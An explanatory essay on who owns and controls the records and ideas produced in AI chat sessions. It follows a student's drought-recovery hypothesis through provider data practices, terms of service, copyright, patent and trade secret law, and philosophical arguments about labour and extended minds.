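# Who owns and controls knowledge produced in AI sessions

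## What an AI session produces and what it means to own it

An AI session is a stretch of work that a person does in conversation with an AI system, most often a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The company that runs the system (the provider) normally keeps a session record on its own servers, made up of the person's prompts, any uploaded files, the system's outputs and their order in time. People use sessions to work out arguments, write drafts and look for explanations, so the record often contains co-produced knowledge, meaning reasoning and insights that came from the person and the system working together. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source personal AI agent, calls the question of users' rights over such knowledge "largely unresolved".

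For example, a doctoral student in plant biology might want to know why some seedlings recover from drought faster than others. The student works on the problem over forty messages in a personal chatbot account, without changing the settings. Early on, the student uploads an unpublished draft chapter that includes a labmate's measurements. The model suggests that the faster-recovering seedlings grew from larger seeds, but the student has weighed the seeds and rejects this. The student also rejects the model's next suggestion, uneven watering, because the pattern held in two greenhouses. The model then suggests that fungi in the soil around the parent plants carried over to the seedlings. The student adopts this idea, narrows it to one family of fungi, and by message forty has a hypothesis that an experiment could test.

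### What now exists

The session produces quite a lot besides the hypothesis. The table roughly describes the situation if the student used a personal ChatGPT account on default settings. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and three related help pages, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The last rows use other providers' documents.

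| What exists | Who can see it | Can the student copy it? | Can the student delete it? | What the provider may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The student; authorised staff for certain purposes | Yes, by export | Yes, with exceptions | Train on them |
| The uploaded draft | The same people | Yes; the student also has the original | Yes, but a copy in the file library needs its own deletion | Train on it |
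| The sequence of choices | Anyone who can read the chat | Yes, by export | Only by deleting the chat | Train on it |
| Hidden model reasoning | The provider; the student sees a summary at most | Not in readable form | There is no readable copy to delete | Use it to produce the answer |
| Memory entries | The student sees a summary that may be incomplete | By hand | Yes, separately from the chat | Personalise answers; train on them |
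| Other derived data | Mostly the provider alone | Mostly not | Mostly not | Run, secure and improve the service |
| Changes to a later model | Nobody directly | No | No | Offer the model to everyone |

The sequence of choices has its own row because it is the best evidence of who did what. A finished paragraph about fungi looks the same whether the student or the model came up with the idea. The order of the messages shows the two rejections, the adoption and the narrowing. It therefore establishes the idea's provenance, which is who contributed what, when, and from which sources.

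The student cannot see part of that history, though. Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and providers withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who connect their own software to Claude, explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and they pay for the full reasoning either way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement. If someone later asks whether the fungi suggestion drew on the labmate's measurements or on something the model had learned in training, the withheld text might help answer the question, but it might not, since a model's written reasoning need not reveal where an idea came from.

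Memory entries are short notes about a user that the system saves for later conversations. The student may not have asked for any. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 84 of the entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request; ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they probably missed some indirect ones, but probably too few to close such a large gap. About half of the entries (52%) recorded something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. OpenAI has also introduced a method called "dreaming", which compiles memories in the background from past chats. So after forty messages the account may well hold a note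 that the student studies drought recovery and suspects soil fungi, and deleting the chat does not necessarily delete that note.

Memory entries are one kind of derived data, meaning anything a provider computes from sessions. Users have less control over other kinds. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps safety scores for up to seven years when its automated systems flag a chat. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that it keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes the whole account. Some terms of service explicitly separate derived data from what customers own. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of such terms, quotes the software company JetBrains telling customers that they own their inputs and data, but that "system-generated data" about how people use the product is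 a separate category.

### How a provider stores a session and might train on it

When the student submits a message, the app sends it to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply from the message and earlier parts of the conversation. The provider saves both the message and the reply to the student's account. The export files that Dash and colleagues worked with show that the provider attaches details to each message, including an identifier, the time it was created and the model that answered.

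At this stage the model itself has not changed. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the provider fixed during training. Neither the forty messages about seedlings nor the memory feature changes them. The system stores the note outside the model and adds it to the text of later conversations, so a chatbot can seem to have learned something about a person when the system has only added the note to the conversation.

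Training use means using session records to change the model's parameters, and it happens later and separately. OpenAI divides model development into preparing data, pre-training and post-training. Broadly, pre-training fits the model to a huge body of text, and post-training then shapes how it responds. Before a chat is used for training, the provider checks whether the user's settings allow it and removes some identifying details. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly, making the model more likely to produce text like the examples, or answers like those people rated well.

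The student never explicitly agreed to this. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and concluded that all the major providers train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Providers generally do not train on content from business accounts by default. OpenAI, for example, applies this default to its business, enterprise and university workspaces.

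Opting out also may not keep a whole conversation out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company will not train on new conversations after an opt-out, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could still train on the forty messages already sent. Anthropic's promise also covers earlier chats, but not training runs in progress or finished models. Feedback can override the setting. For example, if the student had opted out at the start and then clicked thumbs-up on the fungi suggestion, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation, presumably including the draft. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways data can enter training: the user's setting, a safety flag, feedback, and an explicit opt-in such as joining a tester programme.

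Deletion has similar gaps. Both OpenAI and Anthropic remove a deleted chat from view at once and from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for those it must keep for security or legal reasons. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipeline for up to five years, but it will not use a deleted chat in future training. Google sends a subset of chats to human reviewers and keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

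De-identification removes names and other direct identifiers from data. It is the right precaution for most privacy worries, but it does very little for the student, who most wants to protect the hypothesis. Anthropic unlinks chats from the user's ID before training, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets. But a filter for email addresses and health details would remove nothing from a paragraph about fungi and seedlings, so the hypothesis would pass through intact.

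Anthropic says that its models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. That seems a fair description of the usual case, and one conversation among millions in the training data may leave no recoverable trace. However, models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and Christakis recommends that providers publish both their safeguards against this and the risk that remains.

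### Six things that people call ownership

Asked about all this, the student would probably say "but it's my work". That could mean several things. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock, in *Own Data?*, a philosophical study of calls for data ownership, found so many different demands under that heading that it became hard to say what, if anything, they had in common. With session records, at least six come up:

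- Title is legal ownership of a thing, whoever physically holds it.
- Custody is holding a complete copy.
- Access is being able to read the record.
- Permission to use covers what someone may do with it, such as quoting it or training a model on it.
- Credit is recognition as the person who had the idea.
- Confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn what the record contains.

The person who owns an output often does not hold a copy of it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* found that several providers assign rights in outputs to users and make users responsible for checking them. So the student may have title to the text of the fungi paragraph (as far as the law recognises any) while the only copy sits on the provider's servers. Requesting an export would give the student a copy of at least the visible part of the record. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and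 it will not contain chats the student has already deleted.

Software developers routinely have custody of a model's reasoning without access to it. Anthropic's programming interface returns the model's full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer cannot read but has to send back unchanged in some later requests.

A student with a university account could read every message but might be unable to export the record from the settings menu, because in OpenAI's university workspaces that option depends on an administrator. Google lets administrators of its workplace accounts decide how long to keep conversations.

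A provider can have permission to train on the forty messages without owning them; the student's acceptance of the terms may be enough. The difference matters because a contract binds only the people who made it, while ownership, as the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition points out in a paper on data ownership, holds against everyone. The institute also warns against the common mistake of thinking that owning a device brings legal ownership of the data it generates. Owning the laptop therefore does not make the student the legal owner of the messages.

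A student can lose confidentiality and keep everything else. If one of Google's reviewers reads the chat, the student still has the title, the copy, the access and the right to publish, but a stranger now knows the hypothesis. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, but the labmate whose measurements were uploaded with the draft never saw that warning.

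Credit follows separate rules, mostly those of the scientific community. The student could get full credit by publishing first, even after losing every copy of the session. If a rival group published the same idea a month earlier, the student would get no credit for having a perfect archive, though it might help in a dispute over who had the idea when.

### Why an idea is unlike a laptop

If a thief takes the student's laptop, the student no longer has it, and if the police bring it back, the loss is mostly repaired. A hypothesis can't be given back like that, but someone who learns it takes nothing away from the student, who can go on thinking about it, testing it and teaching it. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. This counts in favour of sharing, and of training too, since a model that gets slightly better at plant biology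 does not make the student any worse at it.

But secrecy and priority, which also come with a new idea, do not work this way. Once the student shares the hypothesis, the student cannot make it secret again, because deleting a file does not erase what a reader has understood, and Anthropic does not offer to remove a chat from a model it has already trained. Priority means being first. Any number of people can hold an idea, but only one person or group can be the first to publish it, and no court or company can restore that position once someone else has taken it.

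The usual remedy for a wrongful taking, giving the thing back, is therefore unavailable. Any protection has to work before disclosure or consist of money or a correction of the record. This does not show that the provider has harmed the student. Most sessions probably contain no secret worth keeping and involve nobody racing to publish. Someone else may also reach the fungi hypothesis independently, and the student would then lose priority even though nobody had taken anything.

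### Three views

People who argue about session records tend to start from one of three positions. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) describes a similar dispute over whether AI outputs should belong to users, developers or the public domain.

Supporters of user custody argue that the student should hold a complete, usable copy of the record and decide who else may keep or use it, because the student directed the inquiry and judged the answers. Supporters of provider control reply that the provider built the system and pays to run it, and may keep and use the record within the terms the student accepted. The third view is that others also have claims, including the university, the labmate, the authors whose writing trained the model, and the public, which benefits when knowledge circulates.

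Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the hypothesis the student made, given that the decisive suggestion came from the model, and on whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as consent to training. If the same idea appeared in a stranger's paper next year, could anyone show that it got there through the provider's systems? And if only the provider has the full record of how the student got from the first message to the fortieth, what does the student lose by having to rely on the provider?

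## What contracts and the law give users and providers today

When the student opened the account, they accepted a contract that settles, between them and the provider, who owns the text of the forty messages and what the provider may do with it. Whether a person can own the text or the hypothesis at all depends on copyright, patent and trade secret law, not on the contract. Under those laws, the student's position is much weaker than it looks from the contract.

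### Ownership and licences in the terms of service

The large providers offer personal users roughly the same ownership terms. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users keep their rights in their inputs and own the outputs, in which the company assigns them its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make a similar assignment, provided the user complies with the rest of the terms. Google (2026) assigns nothing but promises not to claim ownership of content its services generate. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the personal version of its chatbot, Copilot, also disclaimed ownership of users' content.

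| Account | Who owns the outputs | What the provider may do with the content | What the user may not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal | The user | Provide, develop and improve its services | Models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic, personal | The user, if the user complies with the terms | The same, and develop other products | Competing products or services, including by training AI models |
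| Google, personal | Google makes no claim | Operate and improve its services and develop new ones | Machine learning models of any kind |
| Microsoft, personal | Microsoft makes no claim | Operate and improve Copilot | Any other AI service |
| OpenAI, business | The customer | Provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Competing models, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* | The customer | No training on it unless the customer opts in | Competing products, including AI models |

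OpenAI and Anthropic take a short, general permission to use personal users' content, including for training unless the user opts out. Google takes a formal copyright licence that is worldwide, free of charge and non-exclusive (so the user can license the same content to others). It lets Google copy and modify the content and make new works from it for as long as intellectual property rights protect it. Google explains that it needs this licence only where a user's intellectual property rights would otherwise restrict what it does. It would therefore need the licence for the student's draft chapter, but not for the hypothesis if nobody has intellectual property rights in it. Privacy law may still limit what Google does with the messages.

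Business contracts are more protective, but they protect the organisation that signs them. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement gives ownership of outputs to the "customer" and lists students among the "end users" who may work under a customer's account. If the student had used a university workspace, OpenAI would have assigned its rights to the university, and what the student received would depend on the university's policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that administrators of enterprise and university workspaces may be able to read, share and remove what people write there. If the student registered a personal account with a university email address, OpenAI may move it into the university's workspace, usually after giving notice, and Anthropic reserves a similar power.

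In return, a business customer gets two promises that the student's personal account lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic commit by contract not to train on business content by default, although businesses can opt in through Anthropic's partner programme. Both also promise to treat the customer's prompts and outputs as confidential information, which makes a large difference to trade secrets.

The ownership clauses have gaps. OpenAI excludes the chatbot's spoken replies from the assignment and restricts them to non-commercial use, so a student who talked through the problem aloud would have weaker rights than one who typed. Material that the chatbot fetches from a connected outside application belongs to neither the user nor OpenAI.

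Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have users warrant that they hold all the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs. If the student uploaded the measurements without the labmate's agreement, the student may have broken that warranty. Anthropic's assignment of outputs depends on compliance, so a breach could even put the assignment in doubt. That would probably matter little to the student, since Anthropic may have had no rights to assign.

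If the provider breaks its side of the contract, the student can't expect much money. OpenAI's standard consumer terms exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap liability for everything else at $100 or the fees paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Most disputes go to private arbitration under Californian law. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have the same ownership clause, but consumers can go to a local court under their own country's law, and OpenAI accepts liability for foreseeable losses caused by its breach of the terms.

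### Bans on building competing models

Users who own their AI outputs have less freedom to use them than owners of other text normally do, because all four providers restrict the use of outputs in building other AI systems. The companies want to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers and so cheaply reproduces much of the existing model's ability.

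The bans vary in scope, and the student could easily break one. Suppose the student asks the chatbot to label a thousand descriptions of root samples, then trains a small program on the labels to recognise fungal infection. OpenAI prohibits only models that compete with OpenAI, and a root classifier presumably doesn't. Anthropic bars users from developing competing products or services and gives training AI models as an example, but it is unclear whether that covers non-competing models. Google prohibits using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models, with no mention of competition, so on a literal reading the classifier breaks the rule. However, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to developers who connect their own software to its models, forbid only models that compete with those services. OpenAI's business agreement explicitly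 allows customers to build tools that classify or organise data, provided they keep them in-house, and to customise OpenAI's own models.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that a provider may find it hard to enforce such a ban in court. A software company can normally enforce a licence because copying the software without permission infringes copyright. Model outputs, however, are largely not copyrightable, so people need no licence to copy them. The provider then has to rely on contract law alone. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a contract that forbids people to copy text that federal law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that American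 laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks would help much, and they think bans on competition would be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, providers had suspended accounts for violations, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

The argument is most convincing for outsiders. If the student posts the outputs online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger never agreed to the provider's terms. The argument is less convincing for the student, who did agree, because American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. The provider can also close an account without going to court, so a doctoral student with a year of work in that account would probably take the rule seriously, whatever a court might eventually decide.

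### An assignment of rights that may not exist

OpenAI and Anthropic transfer their rights in outputs, "if any," to users because a company can transfer only the rights it has. They don't promise that any such rights exist. Similarly, a seller who signs over "whatever interest I have" in a field transfers the field only if they own it.

The clause also applies only "as between" the user and the company. It stops OpenAI from claiming the fungi paragraph, but it gives the student no rights against a rival laboratory that never signed the contract. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and that the assignment does not extend to theirs. Two students could therefore each "own" an identical paragraph about soil fungi. This kind of ownership makes more sense as a promise by OpenAI not to claim the text from either student than as a right to exclude everybody else.

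For a right that works against strangers, the student has to look outside the contract.

### Copyright in the prompts, the outputs and the idea

Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The American statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however original. The Supreme Court had already made this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), holding that copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. The main international agreement on trade-related intellectual property sets the same rule for members of the World Trade Organization.

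Copyright does not protect the hypothesis that soil fungi help seedlings recover from drought. A rival could read the student's chat and restate the idea in new words without infringing copyright, even if the student had thought of everything without help. The labmate's measurements are in much the same position, because copyright does not protect facts either.

The student's own writing has a stronger claim to copyright. The draft chapter is an ordinary literary work. A prompt like "Why not?" is too short to qualify, but a three-paragraph message describing the greenhouses and explaining why seed weight can't account for the pattern probably has enough original expression. Copyright lets the student stop people from copying that wording, but the provider already has permission to copy it.

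The main dispute is over outputs. The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concluded that AI-generated material can be copyrighted only where a person determined enough of the expression, and that with current technology prompts alone do not give a person that control. Its example was a picture generated from a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system chose the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added an incongruous human hand, none of which the prompt had specified. In the Office's view, the system determined how the person's ideas were expressed. Revising the prompt many times doesn't change this, because each revision is another attempt to get a result the person likes.

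The Office did recognise that users who put their own work into a system keep their rights in whatever part of it can still be seen in the result. Copyright can also cover original changes they make to an output, and a creative selection or arrangement of outputs. If the student asks the chatbot to tidy up a page of the draft chapter, the student's surviving sentences stay protected. If the student heavily rewrites the model's fungi paragraph, copyright covers the student's changes. If the student pastes the model's paragraph into the thesis unchanged, American law very likely protects nothing in it.

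The courts have settled only the extreme case, in which a work has no human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the Copyright Office to register a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute to count as an author, because Thaler had told the Office that no human made the picture. The Supreme Court's refusal doesn't mean it approved the ruling, since it turns down most cases without giving a view on them.

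*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to the student's situation. Jason Allen made a prize-winning picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with the image generator Midjourney, and said it took at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts that Midjourney generated. Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024, arguing that his prompting was the creative work. By early 2026 both sides had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Allen's argument would give people in the student's position some basis for claiming copyright in the model's wording. But it would not help this student much, because copyright depends on shaping the text, not on directing the inquiry. The student spent the forty messages testing explanations and paid hardly any attention to how the model phrased them.

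A contract could in principle protect an idea that copyright does not. In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), a dispute over a film idea, California's Supreme Court accepted that someone who hears an idea on the understanding that they will pay for using it may have to pay. Under the terms for personal accounts, the student lets the provider use the content and gets no promise of payment or secrecy. This rules out any such understanding, so neither copyright nor contract protects the student's hypothesis.

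### Copyright in China, Britain and the European Union

Chinese courts have been more generous to people who write prompts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger then used the picture without permission. The court found that Li had made personal, aesthetic choices in selecting the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting the results, so the image was his work. It awarded him 500 yuan, roughly $70. A court in Changshu later reached a similar result for a picture made with Midjourney.

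China has no blanket rule in favour of users, though. A court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. In another case, publicised by the Beijing Internet Court in September 2025, a user lost because he had no original records of how he made the image, only a later reconstruction. The student would be better placed than that user, as long as the forty messages still exist. When courts base protection on the choices a person made, the session record can determine whether that person has any right at all.

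Britain's 1988 copyright act, by contrast, protects "computer-generated" works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. It isn't obvious who that is when a student types the questions and a company has built and trained the model. If a British court chose OpenAI, the clause assigning OpenAI's rights, "if any," to the user would give the student an actual copyright. The provision may still have no effect, because a text must also be original, and judges normally look for originality in a human author's choices. In December 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing this kind of protection.

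European Union law has no equivalent. The EU's Court of Justice requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. In 2023, a court in Prague applied that requirement to an image of hands signing a contract, which the claimant said he had requested from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. He lost, partly because his only evidence that he had written the prompt was his own statement, and partly because the court did not regard the image as a human creation.

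These differences matter if someone copies the fungi paragraph word for word. They don't help protect the hypothesis, because each of these systems also excludes ideas.

### Patents

Patent law is the main exception to the rule that nobody owns ideas. A patent can give an inventor about twenty years of exclusive rights in a new and useful process or product, even against people who come up with the same thing independently. Patents do not cover discoveries about nature. In *Funk Brothers Seed Co. v. Kalo Inoculant Co.* (1948), the US Supreme Court considered a case close to the student's. The patent holder had found that certain strains of root bacteria could live together without weakening each other, and sold a mixture of them for treating the seeds of several crops. The Court held the patent invalid because the bacteria's compatibility was a natural fact that the patent holder had only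 discovered.

The student's hypothesis is a claim of that sort, so it can't be patented. A practical application might qualify for a patent, for example a new method of growing the fungi and coating seeds with them so that they survive storage. The patent would cover the method, and everyone would remain free to use the explanation.

The next issue is who invented the method. American law requires a human inventor, as another of Thaler's cases, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), confirmed. The inventor is whoever conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its February 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. Under the earlier guidance, the Office used a test for joint inventors to decide whether the person had contributed significantly compared with the AI system. The new guidance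 drops this comparison and treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they generate ideas. All that matters is whether a human conceived the invention. The joint-inventor test still applies between people, so the labmate could have a claim if they helped conceive the method.

The model's suggestion of fungi does not make it a co-inventor, and the suggestion falls far short of a working seed coating. If the student chose the fungal family, worked out how to grow it and settled on the coating, the student conceived the method. The case is harder if the model wrote the full recipe and the student only recognised that it was good. Treating the model as a tool doesn't change the fact that no human conceived the recipe, so it is doubtful that anyone could validly patent it. Examiners normally accept the inventors an application names, so the problem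 would probably surface years later, when a competitor challenges the patent and asks to see the chats.

The student also has to be careful about when to file for a patent. The United States gives inventors a year to file after they make an invention public, while European patent law generally gives them no such period. In Europe, an invention can count as public once a single person with no duty of secrecy can access it. A private chat is probably not a publication in the ordinary sense, but a challenger could argue that a provider with broad rights to use the content and no duty of confidence is such a person. It would be safer to file before describing the invention in a chat, or to use an account with a confidentiality clause.

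### Trade secrets

Of these bodies of law, only trade secret law could protect the hypothesis while it is still just an idea. In the United States, information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law sets a similar test. The student's idea could pass the first part if, say, a seed company would pay to hear it before its competitors did. A hypothesis that matters only to other academics would have trouble passing, and a student who plans to publish will end the secrecy anyway.

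Whether typing a secret into a chatbot forfeits trade secret protection depends heavily on the type of account. The usual starting point is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court explained that people lose a trade secret when they disclose it to others who have no obligation to keep it confidential. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business agreement both classify prompts and outputs as confidential, restrict which staff and contractors may see them, and limit what the provider can do with them. A firm that uses such an account has shared its secret in roughly the way it would with an outside laboratory under a confidentiality agreement.

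OpenAI's and Anthropic's personal terms contain no such promise. Their privacy policies limit what the companies do with personal information, but a hypothesis about fungi isn't really personal information. An opponent in court would point out that the student gave a company permission to use the secret to improve its products, left training switched on and had no assurance of secrecy. With Gemini, the opponent could also cite the warning about confidential information, which the November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* gave Starter Edition users in capital letters.

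The student could fairly reply that the law requires only reasonable measures, and that people routinely keep secrets in ordinary email and online storage. The provider does not make the hypothesis generally known by storing it among billions of other messages. Switching off training would strengthen this reply because it shows some care, but it would not create the missing duty of confidence. The student's protection on a personal account looks fragile, and anyone with a commercially valuable secret would be unwise to rely on it.

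The model suggested fungi in answer to a fairly natural question about seedlings, so it might well suggest them to a rival who asks the same thing. The general idea may therefore be readily available to anyone with a chatbot, and trade secret law allows a rival to discover it independently in this way. The student has a better claim to secrecy in the later messages, where the unpublished measurements and greenhouse results narrowed the suggestion to one family of fungi.

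## The case for treating session records as the user's to keep

The law gives the student only weak protection for what came out of the forty messages, and supporters of user custody think it should change. Their case rests on the work the student put in, the part the record plays in the student's thinking, the need for privacy while an idea is unfinished, and fairness between the student and the provider. People often combine these arguments, but it helps to separate them because they lead to different rights and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

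### The student's labour

The English philosopher John Locke gave the best-known account of how a person can come to own something nobody owned before. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he reasoned that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who gathers acorns in a common wood has mixed their labour with the acorns, so the acorns become theirs, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

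The argument for the student would be that they have the best claim to both the record and the hypothesis. The student owns their labour, and used it to direct the inquiry, supply the greenhouse results, reject two explanations and narrow a third. Neither the record nor the hypothesis existed before, so the student took them from nobody, and everyone else is still free to study seedlings.

Zhu and colleagues similarly think that the memory a personal AI assistant builds up over months is more plausibly the user's intellectual property than a by-product of the model. This memory includes conversation logs and pages of notes that the assistant writes and the user edits. They call it a record of the user's "cognitive labor" because the user directs the inquiry, judges the outputs, corrects errors and puts the notes into useful form, while the assistant generates text.

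As a statement of current law, this would be wrong for most of what the memory contains, but it makes more sense as a tentative proposal. The people proposing it build an assistant that keeps its memory on the user's own machine, and they concede that no established legal framework treats the memory as they propose. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the notes as jointly authored and leave open what credit the model's provider should get. Notes that someone has edited for months probably contain more of that person's work than a single chat does.

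The model's part in the work doesn't automatically defeat the student's claim. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine an architect, Anna, who relies on design software. They would credit the design to Anna rather than the software's creator, because it depends on her skill with the program and on how she coordinates her tools. The student coordinated the session similarly. However, the chatbot proposed the fungi, whereas design software doesn't usually propose the building. Locke thought the turf a servant cuts belongs to the master, so a supporter of user ownership might treat the model as the student's servant. The provider could reply that it only lent the model to the student.

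Robert Nozick raised a more basic difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If he pours a can of his own tomato juice into the sea and it spreads evenly through the water, he loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea. Why, then, should someone who mixes their labour with a thing gain the thing rather than lose the labour? Nozick considered the answer that labour makes things more valuable, but then it isn't clear why the labourer should get the whole thing rather than just the added value. A provider could use both points. It spent heavily on the model before the student typed a word, and the student's forty messages might seem as small an addition as the juice.

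I think this works against a claim to the model much better than against a claim to the record.

If the provider trains on the chat, the student's contribution disperses through the model, and it would be absurd for the student to claim ownership of the model. But the contribution stays separate in the session record, where anyone can tell which messages the student wrote.

The student can also accept most of Nozick's point about added value. Only one person can take an acorn, but the provider can give the student a copy of the record and still keep its own. A copy therefore easily meets Locke's condition that as good be left for others. Exclusive ownership of the hypothesis would not, since the student could then stop everyone else from working on soil fungi. So the labour argument supports the student's title to their own words and to a copy of the rest, but gives little support to property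 in the idea.

### The record as part of the student's thinking

The next argument depends on what the record does for the student, regardless of who made the record. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same role in his life that memory plays in hers. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

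If some session records work like Otto's notebook, then a provider that deletes or alters one is doing something worse than losing a customer's file. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, and the student's chat has them only in part:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. A student who rereads the chat before each experiment comes close to this, but one who reads it once and writes up the hypothesis elsewhere does not.
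- The information is easy to get at. The chat mostly passes, as long as the account stays open. Brief interruptions don't matter, since Otto showers without his notebook and Inga sleeps.
- Otto automatically accepts what he finds there. The student shouldn't do that with a chatbot's answers.
- Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier point, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers consider this requirement debatable.

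Automatic acceptance is the hardest condition to meet for counting a language model as part of the user's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people who use a language model well consult it rather than extend their minds with it, because they check what it tells them. The paper prefers the term "AI extenders" for tools that add to a person's abilities without needing automatic trust. Such tools also bring risks that a notebook doesn't, including dependence, manipulation and the loss of the skill they extend.

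This objection applies mainly to new answers. The chat also stores conclusions the student has already checked, such as why seed size can't explain the pattern, and the student can sensibly rely on those without weighing the seeds again. The settled conclusions in a record are therefore much more like Otto's notebook than the chatbot is.

Memory entries do worse on past acceptance, since ChatGPT writes most of them unprompted. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), a designer, gives an example of this problem in *The Interface Is Downstream*. Ouilhet Olmos built an AI agent, Alicia, that answers questions from a personal archive of notes, some of which Alicia wrote. In one answer, Alicia took a claim from its own earlier summary but cited a book note that the summary had credited, even though the note didn't support the claim. A reviewer then checked 33 citations and judged that an intermediate document had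 supplied the whole claim in 16 cases and part of it in four. This is one person's archive, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But someone who trusted such an archive as Otto trusts his notebook would rely on ideas they had never accepted.

Clark is fairly relaxed about AI as a thinking aid. In a 2025 essay, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argued that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. But not every combination of a model and a store of text counts as an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that retrieves passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers, and concluded that the chatbot and its store did not together form an extended system. That conclusion doesn't settle the student's case, because it concerns a model relying on a store of text, while the student is a person relying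 on a record.

It matters who is at the centre, though. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, then challenges that view with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition". If a session worked that way, the record might belong to the chatbot's thinking as much as the student's. That seems a strange description of these forty messages, since the student brought the question and will test the answer.

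Some philosophers require less than Clark and Chalmers do to count a tool as part of someone's thinking. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theories on which the tool can complement the brain instead of doing the same job. The whole chat could then count as part of how the student reached the hypothesis. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between deliberate creation and extended thinking. This may fit the fungi suggestion best, because the student neither dictated it nor looked it up. But the more a theory treats the thinking as joint, the less it supports a student's claim to all of it.

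Other critics deny that minds extend into objects. Clowes and colleagues describe the rival theory of embedded cognition, in which a notebook influences Otto's mind from outside but never becomes part of it. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, reports the worry that if minds can extend into objects, the whole environment might count as mind. Capriati also thinks that thoughts and stored data belong to different categories, which would explain why someone searching our phone seems less serious than someone reading our mind.

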